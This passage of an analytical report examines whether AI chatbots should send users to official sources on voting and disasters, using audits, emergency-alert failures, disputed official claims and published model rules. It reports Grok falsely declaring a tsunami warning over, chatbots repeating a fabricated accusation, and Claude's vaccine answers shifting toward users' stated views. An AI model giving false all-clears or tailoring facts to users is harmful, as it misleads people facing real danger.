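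For these reasons, 1% is probably too low an estimate of the click rate for an election banner, but it isn't clear by how much. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published click rates for their election referrals. OpenAI's 2024 count of referrals to CanIVote.org measures only how often the suggestion appeared.

Survey evidence gives some reason to expect more clicks on official links. AFP cites a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information, but only 40% trusted the tools on when, where and how to vote. If people acted on that distrust, many would check an official page. But many of those who distrust the tools may never ask a chatbot about voting, and people often rely on things they say they don't trust when checking takes effort.

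Randomised experiments would give better evidence, but those on chatbots and elections have mostly tested information given within the chatbot. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested "prebunking", or preparing people for a false claim before they meet it. They surveyed 5,432 registered voters shortly before the 2024 election and 4,385 the week after it, and measured belief in false election claims. The AI-generated material was either an article or a conversation with a chatbot. This design can show whether a correction works on people who receive it, but not whether they would leave a chatbot to look for one.

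*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, describes an experiment that is closer to a voter's real choice. The researchers randomly assigned California voters to use either a chatbot with access to the state's official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures or a traditional digital guide. This is a good test of whether a chatbot is a better way to read official information. But the researchers gave both groups that information, so nobody had to decide whether to click through to it.

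Another experiment suggests why people may not check official sources. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) tested a voter information chatbot on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used it rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, and reported a stronger intention to vote. If people feel the same way about ChatGPT, they will be satisfied with its answers and have no reason to check them, which is a problem when the answers are wrong.

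A company could learn more by showing different banners to randomly chosen users and then asking whether they know their registration deadline. A test that hid the link from half of the voters using its chatbot just before a national election would be hard to justify. The company could avoid that problem by comparing two wordings of the banner, or by testing it on questions about a less urgent official deadline.

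### What a click rate would mean for 1,000 voters

A rough calculation shows how much the missing number matters. Suppose 1,000 voters each ask a chatbot one question about voting logistics, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead them, as in the October sample. Then 59 people would get such an answer. Assume all 59 would otherwise act on it, each sees a link to a correct page, and they click as often as other users do. Also assume everyone who clicks notices the contradiction and follows the official page.

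If 1% of misled voters click the link and get the right answer, it helps about one voter for every 1,700 who ask. If 10% click, it helps about 6 in every 1,000 who ask, and if 50% click, about 30. Even in the most hopeful case, half of the misled voters still have the wrong answer.

Several of the assumptions are generous. If the link appeared in only 39.4% of answers, which is how often ChatGPT mentioned a state election site, the 10% case would fall from about 6 voters to 2.3. Misled voters may also click less often than other people, because they have no reason to doubt a confident wrong answer. Some of the 59 would have learned the right date from a poster or a relative even without the link.

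Under these assumptions, a banner link that 10% of people open does as much good as cutting misleading answers by a tenth, from 59 to about 53. If integrating Democracy Works' data removed half of the misleading answers, it would do more good than a banner that fewer than half of users clicked. Nobody has shown that it removes half, but improving the answer is usually better than adding a banner because it helps everyone who reads the answer, including people who never click a link.

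A link still has some value. It takes almost no effort to display, and among a million voters even the 1% case comes to about 590 people. It can also help users catch errors in integrated data, provided the linked page doesn't draw on the same faulty record. The gain should be largest for products with the worst answers. If a third of Claude's answers about voting are wrong or outdated, a banner with a 10% click rate would lead users to correct information for about 33 of every 1,000 answers, though many of those mistakes wouldn't have caused anyone to lose their vote.

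### Disasters

No group appears to have run a similar audit of chatbot answers about evacuation orders or storm warnings. Most of the evidence is individual cases, such as Grok's false announcement in July 2025 that Hawaii's tsunami warning was over. These cases show that dangerous mistakes happen, but not how often. Grok gave two users opposite answers within four minutes, so a researcher who asked only once could have recorded either answer as typical.

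An audit of disaster answers would also need a different method. De la Fuente and colleagues could write out the correct answers in advance because most voting rules hold for months. During a disaster, the right answer may change before scoring is finished. Researchers would have to record the minute of each chatbot answer and compare the answer with the alerts in force at the time. A saved copy of the official alert feed would make this possible, at least for warnings. Answers about evacuation routes and shelters would be harder to check, since counties don't always announce changes in a form that software can read.

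An episode from the midterms suggests that chatbots would be least reliable in the first hours after a false claim begins to spread. In late October, a clip probably altered with AI spread a fabricated accusation against a Senate candidate in Texas. NewsGuard asked Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot about the accusation, and all three repeated it. When AFP asked again after fact-checkers had debunked the clip, the tools cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft said that little reliable information had been available when the question was first asked. Reliable information would also be scarce at the start of a false rumour about a failing dam, and people may have to decide whether to leave before any official has denied it.

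The calculation for voters doesn't apply well to these situations, because a voter can open an ignored link days later, while a coastal resident may have only minutes. But the resident may also hear a siren, get a phone alert or see the neighbours leaving, so a chatbot's wrong answer may do less harm than seems likely. The Hawaii case can't settle this, since nobody has established whether anyone stayed behind because of Grok.

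## When the official source is wrong, late or disputed

A link to an official page helps only if the page is correct. Officials sometimes issue false alarms, or warn people after the danger has reached them. They may also give an answer that other officials dispute, or change one for reasons that critics call political. How badly this misleads a user depends partly on whether the AI product directs the user to the source, repeats the source's information, or treats that information as true and bases advice on it.

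### False alarms

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed the message "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." There was no missile. A warning officer at the state's emergency management agency had mistaken a drill for a real attack and sent the alert. The agency did not require a second officer to confirm such alerts, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

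The agency learned of the error almost immediately but was slow to correct it. It told the governor at 8:09 but posted nothing on Twitter or Facebook until 8:20, MPR News (2018) reports. The governor shared the post four minutes later and blamed the delay on not knowing his Twitter password. The correction did not reach phones until 8:45. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and phone networks, found that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the 38-minute delay, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

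If someone in Honolulu had been able to ask a chatbot at 8:30 whether the missile was real, a link to the agency's Twitter account would have led them to the right answer. A chatbot that repeated the official alerts would have reported the 8:07 warning, which the alert system still hadn't cancelled. A chatbot that treated the warning as true might have dismissed the correction on Twitter as a rumour. Connecting chatbots to official alert feeds, as Christian proposes, would not have been enough, because for 25 minutes the correction was on social media but not in the alert system.

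A technical fault caused Los Angeles County's false alarm on January 9, 2025. Officials meant to tell people near the Kenneth Fire, in the San Fernando Valley, to prepare to leave, but nearly 10 million people across the county got the message, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025). The county had coded the alert correctly for a smaller area, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. But the map outline of that area never reached the federal alert system, and the software company Genasys didn't tell the county it was missing, according to the Long Beach Post. The county sent a correction within 20 minutes, but another mistaken message went out the next day.

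A chatbot that matched official alerts to users' locations would probably have repeated this mistake, because the alert was missing the outline that should have excluded most of the county. The chatbot could still have helped by naming the fire and giving its location. But telling anyone to ignore the message would have been reckless, since two larger fires were also burning in the county.

Election offices send false alarms too. The recorder's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, wrongly told 83,000 voters that they appeared to have moved out of state and would lose their active registration unless they responded. Fifield, in *Here’s what voters should do if they get a proof-of-citizenship request*, reports that the office made no public statement for more than a day after the letters began to arrive, while waits at the county's call centre peaked at over 40 minutes. A chatbot that referred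 worried voters to the office would have sent them to that queue. Many voters said a story by the news site Votebeat was the only information they could find.

### Warnings that came too late

On October 29, 2024, floods killed more than 220 people in the Spanish region of Valencia. The regional authorities sent a phone alert at 8:11 p.m., which the investigating judge called "notably late" (The Olive Press, 2025). Most of the victims had disappeared between 7 and 8 p.m., according to the judicial investigation (Safe Communities Portugal, *Spain/Floods*). The head of the emergency coordination service later testified that officials had already considered an alert at 6:35 p.m. (Ara, *The head of 112 admits that the Spanish government had already considered*). The judge said officials had enough information but ignored it, failed to grasp its importance or did not act on it (Reuters).

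The text of the alert may have been wrong as well as late. Particle.news' *Court Files Show Valencia Drafted Es-Alert at 18:37* says the alert told people to stay at home instead of seeking higher ground. That might have been good advice in the afternoon, when it would have kept people off the roads. But by 8:11 p.m., a chatbot that repeated it word for word could have led someone to stay on a flooding ground floor.

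In the Texas floods of July 4, 2025, one official body warned people while another was silent. At least 135 people died, 117 of them in Kerr County. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) found that the weather service sent a flash flood warning to phones at 1:14 a.m., about 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage at the community of Hunt. Kerrville, farther downstream, got only 26 minutes' warning. But the manager of an inn in Hunt told KSAT (2025) that his first phone alert came at 5:30 a.m., after the water had begun to recede.

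County officials did far less. Forecasters started calling them at about 3:38 a.m. but didn't reach the sheriff's office until 4:32 or the emergency management coordinator until 6:19. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the coordinator and the head of county emergency management both testified that they had been asleep. At 4:22 a firefighter asked the sheriff's office to send residents an alert through CodeRED, the county's own system, and a dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025) reports that the county later confirmed a 40-minute delay. But *Kerr County officials waited 90 minutes to send emergency alert* (Rosenfeld, Kofsky and Romero, 2025) puts the delay at 90 minutes, based on dispatch recordings.

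Someone in a riverside cabin in Hunt might have woken at 3 a.m. and asked a chatbot, "Is Kerr County evacuating?" If the chatbot had linked to the county's website, the user would have found no evacuation order. The reply "The county has not issued an evacuation order" would have been accurate, but the user might have gone back to bed. The worst answer would have been that the cabin was safe because the county had not ordered an evacuation. All three answers would have failed the user because they relied only on the county, when the agency that forecasts floods had been warning of one for almost two hours.

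A chatbot could even have warned Kerrville residents about the flood before they got alerts on their phones. At 3:33 a.m. the weather service issued a river flood warning for the town, two hours before the flash flood warning that reached phones there. River flood warnings don't activate phone alerts, broadcast alerts or weather radio, but the service posts all its active warnings on its website. The warning predicted only moderate flooding, so it understated the danger, but a resident who asked about the river at 4 a.m. would still have been better off knowing about it.

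### When officials disagree or withhold the figures

After Venezuela's presidential election of July 28, 2024, the National Electoral Council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner with 51.21% of the vote, against 44.2% for Edmundo González. It did so without tabulated results from each of the country's 30,000 polling booths, which UN election experts called unprecedented in contemporary democratic elections, according to Newsday. The council still had not published results by polling station when The Carter Center (2025), a US organisation that observed the vote, issued its final report.

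The opposition published its own copies of more than 83% of the tally sheets, which gave González 67% and Maduro 30%. The Carter Center found the records authentic and concluded that they showed an irreversible victory for González, according to IntelliNews' *Carter Center's final report backs claims of opposition win*. If each sheet represents about the same number of votes, Maduro would have only about 42% of all votes even if he won every vote on the missing sheets, compared with about 56% for González.

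A link to the council would have given a user its announcement without the figures needed to check it. The council did declare Maduro the winner, and the declaration had legal consequences in Venezuela, but it couldn't change how many people had voted for each candidate. A chatbot asked who got more votes therefore had no reason to treat the announcement as final, and by the time of the Carter Center's report it had good reason to say González.

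Federal and state bodies came into conflict over voting from abroad in the 2026 US midterms. Many states let American citizens who have never lived in the United States vote where a parent or other relative last lived. Since 2013, the two main federal forms for overseas voters had included a box for these citizens. In late August, the Pentagon, which runs the federal programme for overseas voters, removed it. Civilians now had to swear that they either intended to return to the country or were uncertain about returning, according to NPR's *Trump officials changed forms for overseas voters amid a GOP push* (2026).

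The Pentagon said the old forms might confuse voters about their eligibility under federal law, and that it had changed its interpretation of that law. Advocates for overseas voters expected the new forms to cause more confusion and noted that Republicans were suing states to stop these citizens from voting. But the Pentagon also told NPR that states administer elections and could process any form with the information they needed. Rivas reports in *Trump administration removes resources to help U.S. citizens born abroad vote* that the government also deleted state-by-state guidance on these voters from its federal guide.

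A chatbot that treated the new form as a list of who may vote could have wrongly told an eligible citizen in Paris that they could not vote. Linking to the federal guide would have helped little more once the guidance was gone. The chatbot needed to ask where the user's parents last lived in the United States and then check that state's rule. That check would have mattered for someone whose parents last lived in North Carolina, where Republicans had won their court challenge.

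The dispute over mail ballots was harder to explain because the law kept changing. In March, President Trump ordered the Postal Service to deliver ballots only to voters on approved lists. In late August, the Supreme Court lifted a block on the order without deciding whether it was legal. A judge soon blocked the Postal Service's new rule, and in mid-September the Supreme Court stopped the restrictions for November, according to *Election officials played a key role in the Supreme Court battle* (Nissenbaum, 2026).

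In the meantime, Oregon's secretary of state told voters to expect their ballots as usual and told clerks to record any contradictory instructions from postal workers, according to the Oregon Capital Chronicle's *Oregon Secretary of State* (2026). Pennsylvania's election chief said that "at present, nothing has changed", WHYY's *Pa. election chief* (2026) reports. A chatbot that answered "Can I vote by mail?" with accurate news of the August ruling would still have misled the voter.

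Federal claims about noncitizen voters show why it matters whether a chatbot attributes a claim to its source or states it as fact. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced that it had found close to 16,000 noncitizens on Nevada's voter list. A DHS official later told Nevada in a call that the number was "the ceiling" and that staff still had to review each voter. The next day the department sent the state a list of 185 people it was confident were noncitizens, along with more than 6,000 likelier matches it had yet to review, according to NPR's *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (2026). It was accurate to report that DHS said it had found close to 16,000 noncitizens, but even the department could not support the claim that Nevada had that many noncitizen voters.

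### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) webpage said that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. The revised page says that the evidence doesn't support the claim that vaccines don't cause autism, because research hasn't ruled out that infant vaccines cause it. *CDC Updates Website Page to Implicate Vaccines in Autism* (Fitch, 2025) reports that the agency gave two further reasons, saying that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link and that the government had begun a comprehensive assessment of the causes of autism.

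The first reason is a poor one for withdrawing a conclusion that decades of research support. It is true only in the narrow sense that no set of studies can rule out every possible effect of every vaccine, and the same could be said of almost any medicine. The revised page cited no new research, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). CDC officials told reporters that political appointees had made the change without consulting the relevant staff (CBS News, *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*). The critics' charge of political motives is therefore well supported, but a chatbot can detect that the evidence hasn't changed without judging anyone's motives.

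A chatbot that sends a worried parent to this page is now sending them to a misleading claim published by the CDC. If it writes "The CDC says that studies haven't ruled out a link", it reports the page correctly but leaves out what most parents want to know. If it treats the page as correct, it tells the parent that the question is open.

ChatGPT did none of these in an informal test in October 2026. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that ChatGPT said the best available evidence shows that the measles vaccine does not cause autism, but cited the CDC when recommending two doses. These answers are consistent because the CDC decides what it recommends, but not what causes autism.

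A larger audit, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), is consistent with this. It scored 5,400 answers about vaccine safety from six AI systems on a scale where 10 represented the scientific consensus. Four systems averaged at least 9.62 when users didn't state their views. Claude averaged 8.44 for those users but at least 9.87 for users who stated a view, whether they were sceptical of vaccines or not. A single AI model scored all the answers. The audit is also only indirect evidence about the CDC's page, because it covered vaccine safety in general.

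Models that resist a bad revision might also resist a good one. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) tested models on claims presented with 16 combinations of source authority and evidence. On false claims such as vaccines causing autism, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, moved slightly towards the claim only when both the authority and the evidence were strong. That is reassuring about vaccines, but a model trained on older research should change its answer considerably if an agency discovers a real side effect next year. The experiment's false claims can't show whether it would.

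The US government's own chatbot, America.gov, handled the disagreement very differently. The White House launched it in September 2026, and it answers only from official government sources. When a doctor asked it about vaccines and autism, it replied that the CDC's pages did not all agree and quoted both versions. It then said it could not verify a single federal conclusion covering every vaccine, according to CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. This was an honest account of the government's position, but a parent wants to know whether the vaccine is safe. When official pages conflict, a chatbot restricted to them can only describe the disagreement.

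America.gov did worse on the hepatitis B vaccine. In December 2025, the CDC stopped recommending a dose for every newborn, but in March 2026 a federal judge paused the change and restored the earlier recommendation. The doctor asked about the newborn dose in three ways, and each time America.gov relied on the December pages and never mentioned the court order. The chatbot's stated rule is to prefer the agency that runs a programme and then the most recent official source. That rule led it to the newest page, which contained the change that the court had suspended.

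### What a product could do instead

Each of the remedies below would have helped in at least one of these cases, and each can make things worse in an emergency.

| Remedy | Where it would have helped | Cost in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Name the source and the time of its statement | Hawaii, where by 8:30 the alert was 23 minutes old | Very small, though some people may wrongly dismiss an older warning that is still in force |
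| Show several bodies | Kerr County, where the weather service had warned people and the county had not | Time spent comparing messages |
| Prefer the body that administers the matter | Overseas and mail voters | Dangerous if the product waits for a body that stays silent |
| Report a dispute as a dispute | Venezuela's result | People may hesitate when they need to move |
| Keep general safety advice available | Valencia before 8:11 p.m. | The advice may not suit the local danger |

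Seeking confirmation of a warning can use up time needed to escape and overload emergency lines. A Kerrville resident who spent ten of the town's 26 minutes looking for confirmation would have had 16 left to escape. In Hawaii, so many people called 911 that many calls did not connect. A chatbot can avoid much of these problems by showing the warning at once and checking other sources while the user is already moving. In Hawaii, it could have found the agency's correction on Twitter 25 minutes before phones received one.

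An AI system should need much better evidence to cancel a warning than to pass one on. A false warning usually means a frightening half hour or a wasted drive. A false all-clear, like the one Grok gave during the 2025 tsunami warning, could leave people on the beach. But the harm from false warnings also accumulates. The weather office that covers Kerr County labels all its flash flood warnings as threatening at least "considerable" damage, so that every one reaches phones. That makes sense for any single flood, but it may also have led some residents to sleep through the alerts.

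Sending users to the body that administers the matter works well for voting in the United States, where the states run elections. It fails in Venezuela, because the council that ran the election withheld the figures. It also doesn't help with vaccines and autism, because the causes of autism aren't something an agency administers. A chatbot first has to check whether the body has the power to decide the question. If it does, the chatbot should also check whether a court has suspended the decision, which America.gov failed to do.

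Reporting a dispute can also discourage people from voting. During the fight over mail ballots, a Colorado county clerk worried that constant confusing information would make voters stay home, according to KSUT's *Colorado’s top election official said fight over mail ballots not over* (2026). An answer should therefore start with what the voter needs to do. In early September, a chatbot could have told a Pennsylvania voter to apply for a mail ballot as usual, then added that a court case might change the rules and that the county would announce any change. A voter who read only the first sentence would still have known what to do.

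General safety advice is most useful when officials have said nothing. In the Valencia flood, people died in garages while trying to save their cars. A chatbot could have told someone there at 7 p.m. to stay out of the garage and go upstairs, without claiming to know what the authorities were about to do. The advice has to match the danger, though, because going upstairs could be fatal in a fire.

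### Why officials should usually come first

Even a well-informed chatbot can make an evacuation worse by giving each household advice that seems sensible on its own. Suppose 600 households live close to a fire and another 600 live farther away. Each has one car, and the only road out can carry 600 cars an hour. If the nearer households go first, they all get out within an hour. If the chatbot tells all 1,200 households to leave now, and they do, with the cars mixing evenly, about 300 of the nearer households are still waiting after an hour.

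An evacuation order can prevent this by telling people when it is their turn to leave. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that its zone-based mapping system helps agencies plan and coordinate evacuations. But the Associated Press (2025) reported that the county took 20 to 30 minutes to turn an evacuation decision into a public alert during the January 2025 fires. Even so, a chatbot company can't clear the road for the people it tells to leave, because it has no fire engines or traffic police.

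Officials also have to answer for their mistakes in public. The FCC investigated Hawaii's false alert, and a Spanish judge placed the former head of Valencia's emergency services under investigation. After South Dakota clerks sent voters letters that gave the wrong reasons for restricting their ballots, advocates sued and officials issued corrected notices, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). This accountability can improve the next warning, but it is slow, incomplete and too late to help people who have already died. Los Angeles County's review of its response to the fires, for example, left out the false alert to 10 million people, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*.

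The Hawaii and Valencia cases are well known because officials failed, so they are weak evidence of how often officials fail. The National Weather Service issues more than 4,000 flash flood warnings a year, and few become national news. Chatbots have a poor record too, with a clear error or a misleading claim in 10.9% of their answers to election questions in the October 2026 tests that NPR reported. The two records aren't directly comparable, but they give a chatbot little reason to prefer its own judgement to a current official warning.

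Sometimes people outside the responsible office had accurate information first. The firefighter in Kerr County saw the water before the county sent its alert, and Votebeat explained Maricopa County's letters before the recorder did. A chatbot that ignored such reports would repeat the officials' delay. But telling thousands of people to drive away because of one unconfirmed report would be risky, especially when AI-generated disaster videos are circulating. The chatbot could instead tell people near the river to move upstairs or walk to higher ground, which would help if the report is true and wouldn't add traffic if it is false.

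## What companies and laws have committed to in advance

Hardly any written rule would require a chatbot to refer people near a rising river to official sources. Companies and lawmakers have written several rules that bear on referrals, but companies are free to change most of them, and those that carry penalties cover only certain services or subjects. The main ones are the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave, Google's instructions to the people who rate its search results, and a few European, Brazilian and American laws and codes.

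| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic's general-access models, through training | Every conversation | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's models, through training | Every conversation, though users and developers can change parts of it | OpenAI |
| Google's rater guidelines | People who rate search results for Google | Topics that could affect health, money, safety or society | Google |
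| EU disinformation code, Measure 22.7 | Companies that accept the measure | Topics of public interest, and crises | Independent auditors and the European Commission, for the largest services |
| EU Digital Services Act, crisis rules | The largest platforms and search engines | Extraordinary threats to public security or health | The Commission, though protocols under Article 48 are voluntary |
| EU election guidelines | The same large services | Around elections | The Commission, indirectly |
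| Brazil's election rules | Campaigns, platforms and AI providers | Elections | Electoral courts |
| California and New York chatbot laws | Operators of companion chatbots | A user expresses suicidal thoughts | Injured users in California, the attorney general in New York |

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic published the current version of *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it trains Claude to have. The document's firmest rule on referrals is that, by default, Claude should always refer users to emergency services or give them basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, even if the business that deployed it has instructed otherwise.

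In one of Anthropic's examples, an airline tells its customer service chatbot not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't mistake its remarks for authoritative advice about delays. Claude should normally follow that instruction. But if a customer writes that floodwater is coming into their car on the way to the airport, Claude should give the emergency number or tell them how to get out, even if it says nothing else about the storm. If a voter asks the same chatbot for a polling place, Claude should say that it can't help, so that the voter knows to look elsewhere, but it doesn't have to name an election office.

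Because of the "or" in the emergency rule, Claude can comply by giving safety information without referring anyone. That would have been useful in Hawaii in 2018, when many calls to 911 didn't connect. The rule also doesn't require Claude to accept what an emergency agency says.

Anthropic asks Claude to hold calibrated beliefs, with confidence that matches the evidence, even when this puts it "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should also disagree with experts when it has good reason. This rules out deferring to the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism. But a calibrated model would hardly ever second-guess the Kalamazoo clerk, because the clerk's current notice is the best evidence of where the polling place is. The same standard can therefore lead Claude to rely almost completely on one official source and very little on another.

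Anthropic similarly thinks people can reasonably depend on AI, as they do on a doctor or an encyclopedia they can't check, as long as their trust responds to how reliable the source is. Claude is supposed to use judgement about search results and to treat any instructions in them as information, not commands. For example, it should treat a county page that tells residents to leave as evidence that the county has ordered an evacuation.

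Anthropic also gives a reason not to turn the emergency rule into a general habit of referral. Its current understanding is that training even a narrow behaviour can change a model's broader character. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this didn't help the person, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping. Training it to send every voter to TurboVote could conceivably have a similar effect. The effect may be small for something as harmless as a voting link, but the possibility is a reason to put the link in a banner instead of training the model to give it.

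Outsiders can't know whether Anthropic has a more specific rule about official sources. The company says it may give Claude extra guidelines, including on how to weigh search results of differing reliability, and may use some of them in training without publishing them widely. It promises that they will be consistent with the constitution.

Anthropic's customers have to follow a separate usage policy, and a revised version took effect on November 12, 2026, nine days after the midterms. According to The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude*, the policy bans disinformation about candidates and voting procedures, impersonation of election officials and attempts to lower turnout. A newspaper whose voter guide runs on Claude could follow all of these rules without linking to an election office.

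### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec serves the same purpose as Claude's constitution. OpenAI announced the current version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29, 2026, five days before the midterms. The spec's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a "chain of command" determines which instruction applies when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict.

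The part of OpenAI's Model Spec most relevant to sources appeared in February 2025 under the heading "Seek the truth together". The Volokh Conspiracy's *OpenAI* (2025) quotes the company's summary, which encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. The Spec then favoured accuracy and views supported by reliable sources, but it didn't equate reliable with official. By October, OpenAI (2025) listed ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, such as expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make informed decisions. Linking to the county election office fits that advice well.

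The 2026 revision dropped most of OpenAI's detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of the firmer standards, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The model may take a particular perspective only when a user or developer explicitly asks for it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision and should get both sides' arguments unless they request a partisan view.

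That example doesn't settle the harder questions about official sources because it is too easy. Both sides of a court case have arguments worth reporting, but a county page that lists last year's deadline is wrong. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains more broadly that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

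OpenAI also leaves the final decision to the user. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company says a model can raise consequences someone has overlooked and help them reflect, but shouldn't treat a decision it predicts they will make as one they have already made. If a coastal resident has read the evacuation order and decided to stay, ChatGPT could explain what the order means and what storm surge does to a house, but it shouldn't act as if the resident has agreed to leave. On Raz's account, the order would replace some of the resident's own reasons, so OpenAI's approach gives officials less authority than Raz would.

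The clearest referral rule in the February 2025 text was that the model should always advise a user in imminent danger to seek immediate help. OpenAI put this rule in a section on self-harm, so it didn't cover someone in danger from a flood.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI guarantees that its models will behave as described. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* says Claude's outputs may not always match the document, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a similar admission from OpenAI. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of its Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, used 2,360 prompts to test 16 models against the published specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its main analysis used each developer's own model to judge answers from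 that developer's models. This makes a failure hard for the company to dismiss, but a pass is less convincing because the judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging. Overall scores also don't measure how often voters reach the right office.

### Google's higher standard for some subjects

Google employs outside raters to judge the quality of search results. It uses their ratings to test changes to its ranking systems, but the ratings don't directly move a page up or down. In its guidelines, Google instructs raters to apply a much stricter standard to "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which are those that could seriously affect a person's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. A 2025 revision named elections and voting among them. Google lists tsunami evacuation routes as a clear example of such a topic and an ordinary weather forecast as only a possible one.

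Raters decide whether a topic belongs in the category by considering whether a careful person would look for experts or highly trusted sources, and whether even a small inaccuracy could cause harm. This test is much closer to a general principle than a list of prominent events would be, because it applies to court dates and boil-water notices as well as election dates.

But the category raises the standard for a page without requiring it to be official. Raters look at experience, expertise, authoritativeness and above all trust, so a newspaper's account of an evacuation could rate higher than a neglected county page. The category helps good sources rank higher among the results people choose from, but it doesn't require a link or panel to appear.

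In a 2019 paper on disinformation, Google said that while a crisis is developing, its systems give more weight to a page's authority than to factors such as how recent the page is or how closely its words match the query. This makes sense when rumours are spreading faster than reporters can check them, but the newest page is sometimes the correction. On the morning of Hawaii's false missile alert, a system that gave too little weight to recency could have ranked news stories about the warning above the agency's first message that there was no missile.

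No outsider can enforce either policy. Google can change its guidelines whenever it likes, and a voter who gets a bad result has no claim under them.

### The European code and its click data

Companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok signed a strengthened EU code on disinformation in 2022. Under Measure 22.7, signatories promise to design features that lead users to authoritative sources on topics of particular public interest or in a crisis. Its examples include information panels, banners, pop-ups and maps, so the measure covers features like YouTube's panels and Google's SOS Alerts.

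The measure also calls for data that AI companies haven't published about their US election referrals. For each EU member state, signatories should report which features they run, how many times people saw them and how often people clicked. OpenAI's 2024 count of referrals to CanIVote.org, for example, came without a click rate.

For its first three years, the code was purely voluntary. In February 2025, the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, starting July 1. Companies can still decline to sign, accept only some of the measures or leave, as Twitter (now X) did in 2023. But the largest services must now pay independent auditors to check whether they are keeping the commitments they accepted. The Commission can also take the code into account when it judges whether a service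 has done enough about the risks it creates.

A platform that promises panels and click data can be audited on those commitments, which gives companies some reason to promise nothing. The law partly corrects for this, because a large service that makes no such commitments may have to show that it reduces the same risks in another way.

### What the Digital Services Act adds in a crisis

Article 48 of the act lets the Commission invite platforms to draw up voluntary crisis protocols. A protocol may include measures such as prominently displaying information from national or EU authorities or, depending on the context, from other reliable bodies. It must specify who decides that a crisis has begun, how long the measures last and how participants will protect fundamental rights. A public report is required afterwards.

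These requirements address some of the faults in Google's SOS Alerts, where users can't tell who ends an alert or why one never appeared. The option to use "other" bodies is also sensible, because in Valencia a platform limited to the regional government's phone alert would have had nothing to show until it was too late for most of the victims.

Article 36 is stronger. If extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or health across the EU or a significant part of it, the Commission can require the largest services to assess their role in the threat and take effective measures. The company chooses the measures, which can include displaying official information. The requirement can last up to three months and may be extended. Companies that breach the act can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

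Natural disasters can count as crises, but these provisions would be of little use in the first hours of a flood. The board has to make a recommendation before the Commission acts under Article 36, and a flood in one region may not threaten a significant part of the EU. A protocol agreed in advance could work much faster. In November 2025, the Commission said it would prepare one for incidents and crises, though it was mainly concerned with large information operations.

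The strictest duties apply only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Google Search, YouTube, Bing and X have been on the list since 2023. An AI summary inside Google Search is therefore in a different legal position from a small company's chatbot that gives the same wrong answer.

### European guidelines on chatbots and elections

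The Commission's March 2024 election guidelines come closer than the crisis rules to describing a chatbot referral. They recommend that large services help users find official information on how and where to vote, for instance through banners or links to electoral authorities. If a service includes generative AI, it should, as far as possible, base the AI's answers about the electoral process on reliable sources, such as those authorities. It should also warn users that the AI can make mistakes and suggest that they check authoritative sources.

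This combination is better than a referral alone because it also helps voters who never click. But "as far as possible" can be interpreted in many ways, and the guidelines don't cover what a chatbot should do if an electoral authority is itself the problem, as in Venezuela.

The guidelines aren't binding, but a large service that ignores them may have to persuade the Commission that its own measures work as well. The Commission has already used the act to investigate this kind of risk. In May 2024, it gave Microsoft ten days to hand over internal documents about generative AI in Bing, including the risk of invented answers that could mislead voters. Microsoft faced a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover if it didn't reply. This power gives regulators access to information that the American researchers who tested chatbots in 2026 didn't have.

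### Brazil's electoral court

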